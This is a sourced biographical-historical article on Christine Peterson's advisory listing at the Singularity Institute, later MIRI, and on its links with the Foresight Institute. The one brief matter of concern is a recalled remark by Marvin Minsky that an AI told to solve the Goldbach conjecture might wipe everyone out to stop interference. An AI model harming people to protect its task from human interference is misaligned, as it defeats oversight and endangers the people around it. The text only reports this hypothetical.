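# Christine Peterson's Advisory Role with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence

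## Christine Peterson and the two institutes

Christine Peterson is an American writer and lecturer on emerging technologies. In 1986 she co-founded the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology and tries to prepare the public for it. She has also been listed on the advisory board of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded in 2000 to build a superhuman AI that would be good for people. That institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

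Peterson was a listed adviser there, not a director or an employee. An undated Foresight Institute biography mentions the role in one clause, as a seat on MIRI's Advisory Board. Members of an advisory board are people an organisation names as its advisers. They normally have no vote and no legal duty to govern it, since that duty falls to the board of directors. Neither that biography nor the National Space Society's *Christine Peterson Biography* mentions a directorship or a job at the AI institute, which is decent but indirect evidence that she held neither.

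### Foresight and molecular nanotechnology

Foresight grew out of the ideas of Eric Drexler, an engineer who was then Peterson's husband. In a 1981 paper, Drexler argued that chemists who learned to design proteins at will could make simple molecular devices out of them. Those devices could build a second generation of machines, and later generations could build materials and products to an exact atomic plan. This proposed method, in which molecular machines build objects by placing molecules with atomic precision, is called molecular nanotechnology. Drexler called the central machine an "assembler" and imagined it as no bigger than a protein and able to make almost anything, including copies of itself. Copying is important because one assembler could make nothing large enough to see, while a population that kept doubling could grow large enough to supply a factory.

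The same property accounts for both the hopes and the fears. According to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), Drexler expected cures for human illness, an end to poverty and the removal of pollution. He also warned that weapons built this way could cause mass destruction. Another fear was "grey goo", in which machines copy themselves without control and destroy whole ecosystems. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (2005), by the historian W. Patrick McCray, credits the computer scientist Bill Joy with making that scenario notorious in an April 2000 magazine article that urged a moratorium on further research.

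Drexler and Peterson left Massachusetts for Silicon Valley in 1985 and opened Foresight in Palo Alto the next year. Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, also published in 1986, brought nanotechnology to general readers. The founders believed the technology was inevitable, so the institute's stated purpose was to organise discussion of its technical and social consequences. In the Foresight Institute's press release *Nanotechnology Think Tank Appoints Scott Mize President* (August 2004), the aim is still to "maximize benefits and minimize downsides of molecular manufacturing".

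Sources differ on who founded the Foresight Institute. The *About* section of its current website names two founders, Peterson and Drexler. Other accounts add James C. Bennett, a space entrepreneur who helped the couple launch the institute, according to McCray (2012) in *California Dreamin'*. The masthead of *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) lists all three as the board of directors, with Drexler as president and Peterson as secretary-treasurer. Bennett was therefore part of the governing group very early, whether or not he counts as a founder.

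That masthead also lists a separate board of advisers: the publisher Stewart Brand, the physicists Gerald Feinberg and Arthur Kantrowitz, and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Peterson thus belonged to an organization that had its own advisers twelve years before the Singularity Institute existed. McCray places Brand on Foresight's board of directors, which is a small mistake unless Brand moved between the boards. Later accounts could similarly mistake Peterson's advisory role at the Singularity Institute for a directorship.

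Many of Foresight's early members came from the L5 Society, a group of the 1970s and 1980s that wanted people to live in space. It never had more than about 5,000 members. Peterson served as its Chapters Coordinator and Secretary, according to the National Space Society, which succeeded it. Bennett later told McCray that Foresight's founders drew lessons from L5 more than they copied it, and that they wanted a smaller organisation that focused on ideas and was less of a mass movement.

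Foresight worked mainly through its conferences. The first took place in October 1989, when 150 invited participants met in a Palo Alto hotel because an earthquake had disrupted plans to meet at Stanford University. The Foresight Institute's *1989*, an anniversary article that draws on newsletters of the time, describes a programme that mixed laboratory results with talks about consequences. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, spoke on controlling machines that replicate themselves, and Kantrowitz argued for keeping research open instead of classified. By November 1998 the conference had about 300 registered attendees and a Nobel laureate, the physicist Steven Chu, as keynote speaker. But MIT Technology Review reported that few experimental chemists or physicists accepted Drexler's assembler, and that many researchers preferred to ignore his ideas.

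The quarrel became public in 2003, when *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange in which the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that molecular assemblers were physically impossible and Drexler defended them. Foresight had helped make nanotechnology a national subject, and by then the US government was spending close to $1 billion a year on it, but most of it went to materials science and nanoscale devices rather than the field's founding idea, molecular machines. McCray records Drexler's complaint that officials had dropped molecular machines for fear that public worry would endanger their funding.

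### Peterson's working record

Peterson has a degree in chemistry from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to *Christine Peterson*, the current biography on the Foresight Institute's website. McCray gives the subject as chemical engineering, but Foresight and the National Space Society both give chemistry, and they are closer to the source. Peterson spent most of her career, however, running an organisation. In 1988 she edited Foresight's newsletter and kept its accounts. She later became its executive director and then its president. In August 2004 she handed the presidency to Scott Mize and became vice president for public policy and education. She was president again by the time of SVOD's biography *Christine Peterson*, which calls Foresight the Foresight Nanotech Institute, its name from 2005 to 2009.

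Peterson directed many of the conferences on molecular nanotechnology and organised the Feynman Prizes, which Foresight has awarded since 1993 for research that advances atomically precise construction. In McCray's view, the prizes for several years connected mainstream laboratories with people designing things that nobody could yet build. He also describes Peterson, Drexler and their colleagues as successful fundraisers, whose donors included software entrepreneurs and ordinary programmers with money from a stock-market flotation. Peterson told McCray that software people took to nanotechnology because they were used to controlling discrete things and loved the idea that "they could do with atoms what you can do with bits".

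In her writing from these years, Peterson consistently asked what people should do in advance about a technology that did not exist yet. In an article for the October 1988 newsletter, for example, she expected more than 10,000 species a year to die out in the 1990s and proposed that Foresight coordinate the freezing of tissue samples from as many of them as possible. Future molecular machines might then restore the species from their DNA. She anticipated the objection that this would draw effort away from protecting habitats, and replied that the samples would cost very little by comparison and that many species would otherwise be lost for good. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which she wrote with Drexler and the writer Gayle Pergamit, took the same approach to nanotechnology as a whole and outlined its possible abuses alongside its medical and environmental uses.

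Peterson also served on California's Blue Ribbon Task Force on Nanotechnology, the editorial advisory board of NASA's *Nanotech Briefs* and the advisory board of the International Council on Nanotechnology. She testified before the US Congress. In 1998 she coined the term "open source software" when programmers were looking for a less confusing name than "free software".

None of her biographies explains why the AI institute appointed her, but the most plausible reason is her experience. By 2000 Peterson had kept a small nonprofit going for fourteen years, working on a powerful, hypothetical technology that many scientists did not take seriously. She knew how to bring researchers, donors and officials together to discuss it, and an organisation that meant to do the same for superhuman AI had few other people to ask. Her technical background in AI was slight by comparison, and nothing in the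 biographies suggests that she did AI research.

### The Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute came out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. One gathering place for transhumanists was the mailing list of the Extropians, a group active from the late 1980s to the 2000s, whose members discussed nanotechnology and superintelligent AI well before either was a common topic. Many of them expected a technological singularity, a hypothesised point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes very fast and hard to predict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the idea, imagined people and machines merging, with tiny robots enhancing the human brain. McCray sees "secular millenarianism" in such visions, meaning that they forecast the world's transformation by extrapolating from present engineering.

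Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-described researcher in this circle, wanted to bring about the singularity. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he set out the technologies and resources this would take and proposed an institution to do it. He posted the plan to the Extropians and two other mailing lists on 1 January 2000. On 27 July 2000, aged twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs. The founding date comes from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that outsiders compiled from web pages and tax filings.

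The institute gained tax-exempt status as a charity in April 2001. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an announcement on Foresight's website, Yudkowsky said the institute would design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and modify itself. Each round of changes would leave the program better at making the next, until it exceeded human intelligence. A program that makes itself far more intelligent than its makers may not keep goals they would like. During the institute's first three years, Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. His remedy was "Friendly AI", a superintelligent AI designed to have goals that benefit people.

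US charities state their main purpose each year on a tax form, the Form 990, and Timelines reproduces the institute's wording from these returns. From 2000 to 2006 the stated purpose was: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 the institute changed this to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and added supporting research and fostering a community of researchers. The 2010 version kept both parts, put more weight on theory, and added a much broader aim, to "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". By 2013 the purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". Building such an intelligence was now the last of four listed activities, after research, raising awareness and advising others, and was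 to be done "as necessary".

These changes affect how useful an adviser like Peterson could be to the institute. Someone who runs conferences and sits on policy panels can help a group that wants to build a research community more than a group of programmers writing a seed AI. The 2010 wording is also broad enough to include nanotechnology. But statements on a tax form are only a rough guide to what an organisation does. In April 2013, when "raise awareness" was newly among its official purposes, the institute announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI.

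The two institutes became neighbours before their stated missions converged. In its first years the Singularity Institute operated mainly over the internet. Its volunteers began developing a programming language, Flare, in 2001, and the institute cancelled it two years later. The institute hired Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004, and on 2 February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Foresight had been there since 1986, and both organisations could look for supporters among the same software engineers and investors. The Singularity Institute held the first Singularity Summit, its public conference on the future of AI, at Stanford in May 2006.

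In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had started, announced that it had acquired the Summit. The sale included the Singularity Institute's name, and on 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Any biography of Peterson that places her on the advisory board of "MIRI" must therefore have been written or revised after that date.

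## What the advisory listing shows

Peterson became an adviser long before the institute took the name MIRI. The Singularity Institute announced its advisory board on 14 October 2004 with two members, Peterson and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The date comes from *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute. Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing, joined later in 2004. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, joined on 13 February 2006, according to Timelines.

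The October date is plausible but secondhand, and the Wikipedia text differs by a few days from the institute's own account of other events. For example, it dates the founding to 22 July 2000, while the institute's website gave 27 July. Other evidence gives some support for autumn 2004. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, a bulletin sent out that May, directed readers to a web page about the institute's board and staff but did not mention advisers. The Wikipedia text calls Peterson a vice president of Foresight, a post she had held only since August. On 8 October, the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a futurist group, used the same title when it announced her as a conference speaker.

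However, the Wikipedia text uses the name "Foresight Nanotech Institute", which Foresight adopted in 2005, so someone wrote or edited the sentence months after the event. Timelines draws on the institute's news page for several events of 2004 but has no entry for the advisory board. Peterson was therefore probably appointed between mid-May 2004 and 1 November 2005, when the blogger posted the copy, and 14 October 2004 is the best single date available.

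Five later pages connect Peterson with the institute. One is a second copy of Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* article, from April 2011. Two are biographies on Foresight's website, and the other two are MIRI's *Our Team* page and a short page on the same site about Peterson alone. Where a page has no publication date, the table gives the month of the stored copy.

| Date | Page | How Peterson appears |
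|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2005 | *Yudkowsky* (Wikipedia copy) | One of the first two members of the advisory board |
| 7 April 2011 | Wikipedia (later copy) | On the advisory board with Bostrom, de Grey and Thiel |
| Undated, after 30 January 2013 | Foresight Institute, archived biography | "serves on the Advisory Board" of MIRI |
| December 2024 | MIRI, team page | One of four "Spotlighted Advisors", with Victoria Krakovna, Steve Omohundro and Stuart Russell |
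| March 2026 | MIRI, page for Peterson | Name and "Founder, Foresight Institute" only |
| November 2026 | Foresight Institute, current biography | Adviser to MIRI and four other bodies |

MIRI's team page is the best evidence that Peterson held the role, because the organisation was naming its own advisers. The Foresight biographies give her side, so both parties have acknowledged the role. The Wikipedia copies are weaker evidence. They are two versions of one article, and the 2011 version has no footnote for its sentence on the advisory board and carries a notice asking for better references. Opensource.com and the Global Healthspan Policy Institute's *Christine L. Peterson* copy the sentence about MIRI word for word from Foresight's archived biography, so they don't independently confirm it.

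It is harder to tell how long the role lasted. In December 2024 MIRI's team page still listed Scott Garrabrant as a full-time researcher, although according to Timelines, Garrabrant's team had left that June. If the page was six months out of date on full-time staff, it could be years out of date on an outside adviser. The March 2026 version does not contain the word "adviser", and Foresight's current biography could also be out of date. No page gives a term, a renewal or an end date. Peterson may have served without a break since 2004, but the listings are too far apart to prove it.

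### Biographies that leave the institute out

Two older biographies of Peterson list several of her boards but not the Singularity Institute's. SVOD's biography, written between 2005 and 2009, lists her nanotechnology posts and a firm called Alameda Capital. The biography on the website World Transformed lists Blue Oxen Associates instead of Alameda Capital. It is probably a little later, because it refers to California's nanotechnology task force in the past tense and uses Foresight's plain name again.

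Peterson was probably advising the Singularity Institute in the later 2000s, even though these two biographies don't mention it. The two Wikipedia copies put her on its board in 2005 and again in 2011, and short biographies are selective. Both of these introduce her as a speaker on nanotechnology, and a small AI nonprofit would have meant little to most of that audience. Foresight's own biographies of her also differ in what they include. The archived one mentions MIRI but not the National Space Society or the three other bodies that the current one adds, and the current one omits *Nanotech Briefs* and the task force. An omission would be stronger evidence in a document meant to be complete, such as a full CV or the institute's own register of advisers.

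The omissions suggest that Peterson, or whoever wrote for her, did not yet think the post was among those most worth mentioning. Both Foresight biographies list MIRI first among the organizations she has advised. By the time these were written, several of her nanotechnology posts had ended and MIRI was better known, and either change could explain the new order.

### Advisers and directors

The directors of a US nonprofit corporation appoint its chief executive, approve its budgets and owe it legally enforceable duties of care and loyalty. The Singularity Institute was a nonprofit corporation under Georgia law. An advisory board has only the role that the organisation gives it. Its members can usually resign by email, and the managers can ignore their advice.

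The board had final authority over the institute's first strategic plan. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled spending more than a hundred hours on the plan in 2011, working with everyone in the organisation, before "the board ratified" it. Advisers may have commented on drafts, but the plan did not need their consent. A decade later, a director named Blake Borgeson coordinated MIRI's decision about whether to leave the San Francisco Bay Area. Kurzweil joined as an adviser in 2004 and was a director by April 2011, but nothing suggests that Peterson also became a director.

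Charities must name their directors on the Form 990 every year but can leave out advisers who have no governing power, so someone could advise a charity for years without appearing in its tax filings.

None of the listings explains what the institute wanted from its advisers, but similar organisations have been more explicit. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *BPF Advisory Board* sorts advisers by task, with some helping on strategy and fundraising and others on the foundation's public message, media relations and educational materials. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank, had looser expectations. When it announced seventeen new advisers and a search for fifteen more, IEET (2015) wanted them to promote its mission, expand its community and "infuse our progress with enthusiasm". According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Press Releases*, most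 advisory boards are too small to do more than "provide some advice", but its own members had donated money, organised events and joined the staff. The foundation was promoting itself, which makes its view of other boards less reliable.

In 2004, credibility was probably worth at least as much to the Singularity Institute as advice. In the May bulletin, Emerson asked donors to match a $10,000 grant meant to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary, and thanked only two people for gifts above $1,000 in the previous two months. A group that small gained a good deal, at no cost, by putting an Oxford philosopher and the co-founder of an established nonprofit on its website. Peterson could also offer Foresight's contacts. Before the first Singularity Summit in 2006, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, predicted that the institute would "successfully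 emulate the Foresight model" in attracting interest and investment.

An adviser usually gets early access to an organisation's people and ideas, and a public association with its cause. The role can take so little time that one person can hold many such posts. De Grey's entry on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* lists at least six scientific advisory boards, including the Singularity Institute's, and Peterson's current biography lists five bodies she advises. The Singularity Institute also invited volunteers to sign up as advisers in subjects they knew well, and told them to expect occasional questions or a quick chat. Without evidence that Peterson did more, a sensible guess is that her role was similar.

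### How MIRI described its other advisers

MIRI gave some advisers a fuller description. An undated MIRI overview from about 2015 lists six people under "key personnel", including three advisers, each with a full paragraph on his work. Bostrom and Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, each have the title "research advisor", and the cosmologist Max Tegmark is "general advisor". Bostrom's entry adds that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed at Oxford, regularly collaborated with MIRI's staff. No listing of Peterson describes a working relationship of this kind, although the overview gives no example of advice that Bostrom offered either.

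Peterson is not in the overview. A lack of AI research cannot be the whole reason, because Tegmark's entry shows that MIRI had a title for more general advisers. But the overview is a six-page introduction for outsiders, with a contact sheet and a page on media coverage, and MIRI had good reason to fill it with its most recognisable names. The contrast had also disappeared by December 2024 from the team page, where Russell, like Peterson, has only a name and affiliations. Her bare entry there reflects the page's format and is not evidence of her standing. The heading "Spotlighted Advisors" suggests that MIRI had other advisers it did not display.

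### Advice, meetings, payment and endorsement

No known record contains advice that Peterson gave the institute as its adviser. No known minutes, agendas or recollections show that she attended a meeting of the advisory board, or that the board ever met as a group. She spoke at the 2006 Summit, but that was a public conference with a dozen speakers. She may well have advised the institute often through private emails and conversations, which would leave no public trace.

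There is no sign that the institute paid her. In February 2011 its staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it paid salaries of about $80,000 a year to Yudkowsky, $60,000 to the president, Michael Vassar, and $50,000 to the chief operating officer. Some visiting fellows received $1,500 a month plus room and board. These figures cover employees and fellows, not advisers, and only for a single year. A spoken summary could also easily omit a small fee or a plane ticket. Still, nonprofits seldom pay their advisory boards, so it would be surprising if the institute had.

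A public endorsement from Peterson is also missing, although the institute kept a web page of supporters' statements. Emerson's bulletin includes one from Anders Sandberg, science director of the think tank Eudoxa, who called the institute's research "a bold attempt" to explore the limits of intelligence. The closest thing from Peterson is the mention of MIRI in her biographies. By lending her name, she implied that the institute was worth being associated with, but that is a much vaguer commitment than Sandberg's.

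The listing cannot establish that Peterson influenced the institute's research. Showing influence would require evidence that she made a suggestion and that it led the staff to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Neither is on record. The timing of her appointment does not show influence either, because the institute changed direction several times while she was listed as an adviser, and each change has other explanations.

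Those changes also make it hard to read the listing as agreement. In Emerson's bulletin, five months before the advisory board was announced, the institute's aim was to "produce the world's first artificial general intelligence". According to Timelines, MIRI adopted a strategy in May 2024 of persuading the major powers to halt the development of frontier AI everywhere. Peterson was listed under both policies. It is more likely that advisers never had to endorse the institute's current plans than that she changed her mind in step with it. The December 2024 list supports this, since it also includes Krakovna, who was then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose work MIRI wanted to stop. Peterson has also published her own views on AI, some of which differ from MIRI's, and they are far better evidence of what she thinks than her place on its team page.

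## Meetings, people and money that linked the institutes

At least two of the Singularity Institute's founders, Yudkowsky and Atkins, went to Foresight's meetings before founding it. On 18 May 2000, ten weeks before the founding, Yudkowsky published version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI", a long paper on how to build an AI that improves itself. According to Timelines, he rushed it out for a Foresight gathering that began the next day. In his email announcing the paper, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), he said he would take it to Foresight if he could manage to print it, and signed himself "Senior Associate, Foresight Institute". He also posted a notice, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, on Foresight's website.

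### Foresight's gatherings

"Senior Associate" was a class of Foresight membership that people got by donating, so Yudkowsky's signature shows that he supported Foresight, not that he worked for it. The gatherings were weekends for these members. The registration page for May 2000, Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering "Confronting Singularity"* (2000), lists a fee of $395 to $595 on top of the donation, depending on how early people signed up.

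Foresight planned the May weekend in Palo Alto for about 200 people. Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000) describes workshops of 10, 25 or 80 participants in place of the usual lectures. Each group had to produce something, such as a recommendation or a warning, and the next round of groups started from those results. The organisers wanted an action plan with goals, dates and commitments by Sunday night, according to the invitation, which Grigg copied to the Extropians' mailing list in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute* (2000).

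Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists sessions on several dozen subjects, including AI. Peter Voss, an AI developer, had a session on "run-away AI". Participants were to assume that human-level AI would probably arrive in 5 to 30 years and could rewrite its own goals, then discuss whether anyone could predict or guide those goals. Bostrom is listed beside a session on whether self-improving AI would quickly reach superintelligence or meet diminishing returns. Peterson had a session on Foresight's action plan. So she was helping to run a meeting with the risks of superhuman AI on its agenda before the Singularity Institute existed.

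The list marks many of its names as tentative, and Atkins (2000), in *Re: Confronting The Singularity Conference*, told the Extropians a week later that Minsky and Kurzweil had not shown up. He thought the weekend was great for meeting people and finding funding. But he heard little that was new to him, met very few people who wanted to speed up the singularity, and was disappointed that Foresight was staying "very focused on nanotech only". Two months later he co-founded an organisation devoted to AI. Yudkowsky had already proposed such an institution in January, so the weekend at most confirmed for Atkins that Foresight would not take on that work.

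The next gathering ran from 8 to 10 September, when the Singularity Institute was six weeks old. Peterson, as Foresight's president, helped to lead the newcomers' session and to open and close the conference. The advance programme, Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000), lists a talk by Yudkowsky "of the new Singularity Institute" at 3:45 on Sunday about his plan to bring about machine intelligence sooner. Thiel, later the institute's most important donor, was scheduled to talk about PayPal and economic freedom at 1:30 that day.

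The advance programme carried a warning of "many changes" and is better evidence of who agreed to speak than of who attended, but Yudkowsky did give his talk. In an email exchange that October (Yudkowsky, 2000, *Re: 'friendly AI' research*), Atkins mentioned that Minsky had been in the audience. Yudkowsky, unimpressed, recalled Minsky suggesting that an AI told to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a problem about prime numbers, might wipe everyone out to stop them interfering. Yudkowsky considered this an early stage of the problem, saw no sign that Minsky wanted to discuss it further, and wrote him off "unless something new pops up". Minsky was one of Foresight's original advisers, so this was an obvious opportunity for closer ties, but it seems to have led nowhere.

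People from the institute's circle continued to attend Foresight's gatherings. In April 2001 Bostrom gave a talk at one on how things could go horribly wrong, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015). The gathering also had a special interest group on the singularity, according to the Wikipedia copy *Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky returned in May 2003 to speak about seed AI, and KurzweilAI (2003) also listed Peterson, Drexler and de Grey as speakers. In its preliminary programme, *Foresight Vision Weekend* (2003), the Foresight Institute declared that weekend "off the record" and asked for no media write-ups. That rule may be one reason so little survives of what Peterson and Yudkowsky said to each other.

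Foresight ran all of these weekends, and people from the Singularity Institute came as members or speakers. Nothing suggests that the institute helped to organise them. Peterson and Yudkowsky had several chances to get to know each other at these gatherings before she became an adviser, but the gatherings did not link the two organisations.

### Mailing lists and TransVision

Many of these acquaintances began online. Atkins and Yudkowsky met on the Extropians' list and had both posted there for several years before founding the institute. In September 1998 the list also brought in an outsider, hosting two weeks of open discussion with Vernor Vinge, the novelist who gave the singularity its name. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that the organiser had first asked 34 people for written comments and received 13. Vinge was on the programme of Foresight's gathering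 two years later.

People who knew each other online could meet in person at a Foresight weekend. In *extropian sociality*, the Australian writer Damien Broderick (2000) describes flying in from Melbourne for the May 2000 meeting at another list member's expense. He was delighted to meet Yudkowsky "finally", along with the economist Robin Hanson and other Extropians.

A second mailing list, SL4, started in February 2000 and covered superintelligent AI and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Yudkowsky debated Friendly AI there with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007. People could post on these lists without a connection to either institute, so the lists are evidence only of an informal shared circle.

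TransVision was the annual conference of the World Transhumanist Association, an international membership group. The Singularity Institute sponsored it in August 2004 and again in July 2005, when it took place in Caracas. The sponsorship formally tied the institute to the association but not to the Foresight Institute, which reached the same audience separately. A Foresight events list includes a talk at TransVision in 2007 by Philippe Van Nedervelde, the head of Foresight's European branch.

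### The first Singularity Summit

Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program, which studies the relationship between people and computers, hosted the first Singularity Summit on 13 May 2006. Admission was free. The press release that Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, sent round by email names six co-sponsors:

- the Singularity Institute
- Clarium Capital, Thiel's hedge fund
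- KurzweilAI.net, Kurzweil's website
- MINE, a design studio
- the Stanford Transhumanist Association
- United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company

Foresight was not one of them.

When Fight Aging! called the institute the main force behind the event, Emerson replied that this was partly accurate but that it was a Stanford event. Still, the institute did a good deal of the work. Emerson was the first media contact on the press release and shared the moderating with Thiel. According to a comment in the discussion thread *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), the event cost $110,000, and the institute and other sponsors paid all of it.

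The press release names thirteen speakers. Kurzweil gave the keynote, and the release describes both Peterson and Drexler as "nanotechnology pioneers". The others included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Thiel, the futurist Max More, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the novelist Cory Doctorow. Seven of the thirteen had been on the programme of a Foresight gathering between 2000 and 2003: Peterson, Drexler, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Thiel, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson and the futurist John Smart. The Summit therefore brought many people from earlier Foresight gatherings before a larger audience, though Foresight had no official part in it.

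According to Foresight's events list, Peterson went on to speak at the 2007 Summit, join a nanotechnology panel at a workshop the day before the 2008 Summit, and sit on a panel about advances in AI in 2012. These invitations fit her role as an adviser, but she was also one of the best-known speakers on nanotechnology in the area, and the organisers might well have invited her even if she had not been an adviser.

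### People with posts at both institutes

Four people, including Peterson, are known to have held posts at both institutes. Their posts ranged from running an institute to advising on a newsletter or a grant fund.

| Person | Singularity Institute or MIRI | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Christine Peterson | Adviser, probably from October 2004; on the team page in December 2024 | Co-founder in 1986; later executive director and president |
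| Ray Kurzweil | Adviser from late 2004; director by April 2011 | Adviser from about early 2002; still on the list in July 2013 |
| Aubrey de Grey | Adviser from late 2004; still on the board in April 2011 | Editorial adviser, on the list in July 2013 |
| Lisa Thiergart | Research manager, on the team page in December 2024 | Grant adviser to the Foresight Alignment Fund, according to the same page |

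Foresight Institute's undated announcement, *Kurzweil, Gilmore join Foresight Board of Advisors*, most likely dates from early 2002, since it appears on the institute's blog beside an item about a press release of 14 February 2002. SourceWatch's *Foresight Institute* reproduces the adviser list from July 2013, which still includes Kurzweil. Unless he left and came back, he was advising Foresight while he helped to govern the Singularity Institute. No known record shows when he became a director there.

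Kurzweil came closest to linking the leadership of both organisations, but the link was weak because he had a vote at only one of them and so could not have committed both to anything. De Grey had only advisory roles, and the known dates do not prove that those roles overlapped.

The first four members of the Singularity Institute's advisory board all had a connection with Foresight before they joined. Peterson ran it, Kurzweil advised it, Bostrom had spoken at its 2001 gathering, and de Grey was on the programme in 2003. The Singularity Institute may have found them through Foresight, but they also moved in wider transhumanist circles, and Yudkowsky could have met any of them there.

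Drexler had no known post at the Singularity Institute, but he publicly endorsed it, which Peterson apparently did not. *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length report, includes a recommendation from Drexler, identified as Foresight's chairman. He credited the institute with making a start on "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in people's ideas of the future. Drexler was praising a piece of work, and the use of his title did not commit Foresight to a partnership.

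Thiergart's case is much later. According to MIRI's team page, she managed research there and also advised on grants for the Foresight Alignment Fund, so at least one person brought MIRI's expertise to Foresight's funding decisions. The page does not mention any grant from the fund to MIRI or any agreement between the two organisations.

### Thiel's support for both institutes

The Singularity Institute raised $35,000 over about three months in 2004 through a matching campaign. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, Thiel matched other people's donations up to $100,000. Donors reached the limit, so the institute took in at least $200,000. He joined the advisory board on 13 February, six days before the campaign ended. The timing suggests that he was given the seat partly because of his money, although Emerson told Fight Aging! that Thiel had also been very impressed by the institute's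 goals and especially by Yudkowsky's work.

Foresight had put Thiel and Yudkowsky on the programme of its September 2000 gathering, more than five years before that campaign. The event gave them an early opportunity to meet, but the programme does not show that they spoke or that the later donations began there. The journalist Keach Hagey writes in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025) that Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's early investments in AI and helped connect him with the AI company DeepMind.

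By 2011 the institute depended heavily on Thiel. That February, its staff told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell that it had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. His contribution was between 36% and 50% of its income and equal to about half of the $500,000 a year it was spending. The staff gave these rough figures in conversation, but the chief operating officer later gave a firmer figure of $631,794 in gross receipts for 2009, which makes the income range at least believable.

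The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2010 that Thiel also gave money to Foresight, but it did not say how much or when, so his support for the two institutes can't be assumed to be similar in scale. Foresight also had a more formal connection to Thiel at some point through the writer Sonia Arrison, who appears on an undated list of Foresight's directors and was also on the board of the Thiel Foundation. Her two roles did not link Foresight to the Singularity Institute.

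According to Timelines, Thiel and his foundation remained important funders of MIRI until 2015. His opinion of Yudkowsky later reversed. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports from recordings that, in a September 2025 lecture, Thiel described a modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

### The Breakthrough Philanthropy evening

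In December 2010 Foresight and the Singularity Institute both asked for money at an event Thiel held at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. He invited about 200 wealthy guests to hear eight organisations speak for about five minutes each. The other six were Humanity Plus (the new name of the World Transhumanist Association), the Santa Fe Institute, the Seasteading Institute, the SENS Foundation, Singularity University and the X Prize Foundation. Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* reproduces much of the press coverage.

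Thiel's foundation offered to match every dollar that guests gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per organisation per guest. Wade Roush, who covered the evening for the news site Xconomy, estimated that Thiel could owe $1.6 million if 200 guests each gave the maximum to all eight organisations. Guests may have given far less. Any one organisation could receive at most $200,000 in matching money, on top of the $200,000 in gifts being matched.

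Because the limit applied to each organisation separately, a gift to Foresight did not reduce the match available to the Singularity Institute. The two still competed for the guests' money, but Thiel's terms gave guests a reason to split their donations among several organisations.

Thiel told the audience that the eight groups might sound "really weird and really strange" to ordinary people, and argued that anything truly new would. Peterson told the Chronicle that donors with an unusually long time horizon, like Thiel, could put aside "the emotional satisfaction of a near-term payoff" and aim for a very large win. She argued for Foresight by citing the medical and environmental benefits of nanotechnology. Her quoted remarks do not mention AI or the Singularity Institute, although she was probably one of its advisers at the time. She was there as Foresight's president to raise money for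 the organization.

The evening was a joint appeal in that one host chose the groups and set the terms. The groups did not have to work together afterwards, and the guests chose which of them to support.

### No sign of a formal partnership

There is no known merger, joint research programme or grant between Foresight and the Singularity Institute. Timelines' entries from 2000 to October 2013 would almost certainly include a merger, because they cover the Singularity Institute's change of name, its sale of the Summit and its 2008 grant to OpenCog, an open-source AI project. But they leave out the Breakthrough Philanthropy evening, so they could also have missed a modest grant or a jointly sponsored event. The two institutes' tax returns would be a better place to check for grants, since US charities have to report their larger gifts to other organisations.

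## Shared ideas and Peterson's differences with the institute

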